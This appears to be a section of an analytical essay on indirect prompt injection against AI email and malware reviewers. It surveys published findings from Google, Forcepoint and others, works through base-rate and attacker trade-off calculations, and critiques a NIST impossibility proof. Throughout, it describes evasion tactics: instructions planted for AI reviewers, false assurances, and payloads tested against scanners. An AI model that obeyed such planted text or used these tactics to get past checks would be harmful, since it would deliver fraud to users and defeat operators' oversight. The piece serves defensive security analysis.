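Google's *AI threats in the wild*, published on 23 April 2026, describes a similar search of Common Crawl. The researchers looked for common phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of the matching text and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection. The genuine injections were mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, business promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number tried to steal data or delete a user's files, and these looked more like experiments than serious attacks.

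Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say how much the results vary from month to month, so it is hard to tell a trend from noise. The company expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because AI agents are now more valuable targets and criminals can automate their own work.

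Forcepoint published its survey, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a day earlier. It describes ten websites and lists their addresses. One page contained instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another contained a command to delete files. Sewani does not say how many pages the company searched, so the examples show that such pages exist but not how common they are.

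Some of his interpretations also seem to assume too much malice. He treats a page that asks for a poem about corn as a denial-of-service attack, and one that tells the model not to reveal "the flag" as an attempt to steal a key. The flag is the usual prize in hacking competitions, so that page may be part of a puzzle. He calls a string on another page a fake Anthropic control token, but the site's owner may have copied Anthropic's real refusal string.

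Sewani thinks that shared templates point to organised tools, and that one widely copied text may be a test to find vulnerable systems. Shared wording is weak evidence for this, because people also copy jokes and privacy notices. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two companies' surveys and reports that neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

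Many of these reports come from companies that sell protection. Sewani ends his article by telling customers that Forcepoint's product blocks the pages he lists. His colleague Gibney later wrote that indirect injection had become a threat in the field, citing Forcepoint's own findings. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* emphasises that Unit 42 documented 22 techniques, but that count doesn't measure how often attackers use them. The companies' commercial interest affects which examples they publish and how alarming the labels are, but it doesn't make the examples false, and outsiders can check some of them.

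All three surveys searched for known phrases, so they would miss a false assurance written in ordinary language. They did not cover private email or files, where the people most interested in deceiving a security reviewer would place their text. A website can also show an injection only to certain AI agents, in which case an archive like Common Crawl would contain the harmless version.

### What a small loss of accuracy does

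When harmful messages are rare, a successful attack may hardly change what the operator sees. Suppose a system reviews a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 10 |
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 100 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 10 |

In the first row, only 9% of the alarms are true. If attackers then find a method that lowers the detection rate to 90%, ten times as many harmful messages reach their targets. The total number of alarms falls from 10,980 to 10,890, and ordinary variation in the mail could easily hide a drop of less than 1%.

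Random checks of delivered mail would reveal the problem slowly, because even after the attack only about one delivered message in 10,000 would be harmful. It is quicker to send known phishing emails through the system every day and count how many it misses. With 1,000 test emails, misses would rise from about 10 to about 100, but only if the tests included the attackers' new method.

The last row shows why operators care so much about false positives. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth raises the share of alarms that are real from 9% to about 50%, even though the system catches no more harmful messages. An attacker can therefore benefit just by making harmful mail look like a common kind of honest mail, because the operator can't block that kind without flooding the staff with false alarms.

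### Text that addresses the reviewer is evidence

Honest senders seldom have a reason to tell a security model what to conclude. Suppose that 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, and that 1% of those contain text addressed to an AI reviewer. Suppose also that only one in 100,000 harmless messages contains such text, perhaps a newsletter about computer security. Ten harmful messages and about ten harmless ones would then contain it, so a message with such text would have about a 50% chance of being harmful, compared with 0.1% for a message chosen at random.

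The attacker therefore takes a risk by including the text. If the model obeys, the message gets through. If the model notices the attempt, the message may fail when it would otherwise have passed. A simple formula describes the choice:

chance of delivery with the text = s + (1 − s) × (1 − g) × q

Here s is the chance that the model obeys the text, g is the chance that, if it doesn't, it notices the text and the operator blocks the message, and q is the chance that the message would have got through without the text.

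Khodayari and Acharya provide rough values for s and g. They and their colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections they had found, and gave them each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs. The commercial models followed it in 5 of 800 runs and pointed it out in 201. The small open models followed it in 50 of 1,200 runs and pointed it out in 57.

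Suppose a phishing email has a 10% chance of getting through without an added instruction. At these rates, adding one would lower that chance to about 8% against the commercial models and raise it to about 13% against the small ones. Against the commercial models, an instruction would help only if the email's chance without it were below about 2.4%. This may explain why crude instructions still turn up in obvious malware, which is unlikely to get through anyway.

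The calculation is only illustrative. The models were writing summaries, and a reviewer told to look for crime would probably notice more injections. But a model can notice an injection and still follow it, as happened in six runs. The injections were also ordinary ones from the web, and a skilled attacker would write better ones.

Still, the trade-off favours deception that doesn't address the reviewer. A false statement that honest senders also make, such as a claim that an invoice follows a phone call, adds little suspicion. Harmless filler raises less suspicion than an order to the reviewer, but hiding it also creates evidence, although many honest newsletters contain hidden preview text too. The least suspicious method is to send a plausible email with nothing hidden in it from a real account that the criminal has taken over. The reviewer then faces the same problem as the employee who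 reads the email.

The value of this evidence also depends on where the text appears. On the web, most instructions to AI systems come from site owners who want those systems to leave their sites alone or who are joking, so an operator who treated such text as proof of fraud would mostly punish these owners. Sewani notes that security writers use the same phrases to explain injections that software uses to detect them, so the software has to consider whether the text is hidden and whether it is an instruction or a quotation of one.

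### What favours each side

Attackers can use public scanning services to test their malware. On VirusTotal, anyone can upload a file, see which products flag it, then change the file and try again. But VirusTotal shares files with security companies, and researchers found both Skynet and Gaslight there. Attackers can avoid being discovered this way by testing on a private copy of a security product.

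Attackers can use a system's responses to find ways past it without knowing how it works inside. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek studied how an attacker can query a filter to learn enough to evade it, and found efficient methods for linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature. Language models are not linear, so the guarantees for those methods don't apply to them. Nasr and colleagues still found many of their attacks on language models with only dozens of queries.

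Attackers also benefit when many operators rely on the same few models. If 100 employers use different reviewers, each with an independent 10% chance of passing a particular email, about ten will pass it. If all 100 use the same model with the same instructions, nearly all will pass it or nearly none will. The average pass rate is the same in both cases, but an attacker who can test the email in advance will send only a version that passes, and can then use it against nearly all the employers. NIST quotes its scientist Apostol Vassilev making a similar point, that criminals soon exploit a newly discovered flaw in other systems that share it.

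A shared model can help defenders in the same way. When its developer fixes a weakness, every customer who uses the new version gets the fix. The advantage depends on how soon customers upgrade, and the new version may have weaknesses the old one didn't.

A defender can run the same automated search programs as an attacker before releasing a system, with full access to the model and no risk of being blocked. Google reports that its testers constantly attack Gemini and that it pays outsiders who report weaknesses. The attacker's remaining advantage is that one reliable method may be enough, while the defender has to find and counter many and check that the fixes don't block legitimate mail.

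Secrecy makes such searches harder, but it gave one defence only a little protection in tests by Nasr and colleagues. It also keeps outside researchers from finding weaknesses the operator has missed.

Random variation is more useful against targeted attacks than against bulk spam. Suppose an operator picks one of three models at random to check each email. A payload that deceives only one of them gets through a third of the time. This hinders an attacker who sends a single email to one executive, and it makes the results of test messages harder to interpret. But a spammer who sends 10,000 copies still gets about 3,300 through, unless the system recalls the delivered copies when another model flags one.

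Fast updates can make an attack unprofitable even when it works. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) divides each side's costs into an initial part, paid once, and an ongoing part that grows with use:

payoff = reward − initial cost − ongoing cost

Suppose a criminal spends $500 finding a text that gets past a reviewer, then earns $200 a day from it after sending costs. If the text works for ten days, the criminal makes $1,500. If the operator blocks it after one day, the criminal loses $300. An operator can add a rule or blocklist a known payload within hours, while retraining a model takes much longer, so simple filters remain useful alongside a language model. Fast blocking helps less against a spy who needs only one email to reach one person.

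### What the NIST proof establishes

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that, in its words, no fixed set of guardrails is "universally robust" against adversarial prompts. Guardrails are the rules and filters that keep an AI system from doing something forbidden. The proof is in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026.

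Vassilev adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of a 1931 result by Kurt Gödel. Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Chaitin's later version concerns the length of computer programs. A short program can print a million copies of the letter "a", but a program that prints a million random letters has to be about as long as the letters themselves.

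The proof considers statements of this form about a forbidden prompt x:

every program that prints x is longer than n bits

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. If infinitely many prompts are forbidden, then infinitely many of them cannot be printed by any program that short. A program could search through every forbidden prompt and every possible proof until a checker confirms a proof of this for some prompt, then print that prompt. It would need to contain a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits.

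If n is one million, writing it down takes about 20 bits. If the instructions take another 10,000 bits, the whole program has about 10,020. If the program ever found a proof that no program of a million bits or fewer can print a certain prompt, it would print that prompt itself. That is a contradiction, so a checker that accepts only valid proofs can never confirm this of any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

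The theorem concerns the checker's ability to prove how long a program must be, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. The theorem therefore does not prove Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. It applies even to a filter that blocks every prompt, which would stop every attack. The proof also assumes that a program can go through the forbidden prompts one by one, and therefore that software can recognise them.

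A second theorem covers real models, which accept prompts of limited length. Part of its proof deals with the case in which the statement about program length is false. The checker is then right not to confirm the statement, so this part of the proof does not show that the checker misses anything true. The length limit also makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, although nobody could ever compile it.

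The practical claim may still be true, because a useful filter has to accept a wide variety of harmless requests, and natural language offers countless ways to disguise a harmful one. The better evidence comes from experiments such as those by Nasr and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences. But those experiments don't show that every possible defence must fail.

NIST recommends constant searches for new attacks, continuous updates, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly. This advice does not depend on the proof either. The aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than criminals can afford. An operator can raise that cost without a perfect filter, as the example of the $500 attack shows.

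### Permanent management or a marginal problem

Some experts expect the contest to continue indefinitely. Google, writing about the defences in its Workspace office software, says that indirect injection cannot be solved once and then left alone. David C of the NCSC thinks it may never be fully preventable. Dalvi and colleagues similarly predicted in 2004 that spam filtering would never be completely automated and would always need regular human attention, and the history of spam so far supports their prediction.

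On a more optimistic view, better models are making these attacks a minor nuisance. The commercial models that Khodayari and Acharya tested followed fewer than 1% of real web injections. The attack success rates that Anthropic publishes have fallen with successive models, and single attempts on one large benchmark succeed 0.2% of the time against Opus 5. Security companies have described many attempts to deceive AI reviewers but few confirmed successes, although they may miss the successful ones.

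In the base-rate example, if all 1,000 harmful messages contained planted instructions that worked 0.2% of the time, the attack would add about two misses to the ten that occur anyway. At that rate, the operator would gain more by improving ordinary detection. But if attackers searched until they found a text that worked 9% of the time, misses would rise to about 100. The optimistic forecast therefore holds only if the average success rate is low and criminals can't easily find the rare texts that work much better. No published study has measured how easily they can find such texts against a live mail filter or malware scanner.

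The two forecasts also concern partly different attacks. Developers can train a model to ignore orders in an email, and recent results suggest they are getting better at it. Training a model to resist false assurances is harder, because even a stronger model can't verify a plausible claim without outside records. Many operators may also choose small models to save money, and in the tests on web pages, small models followed injected instructions about seven times as often as the commercial ones.
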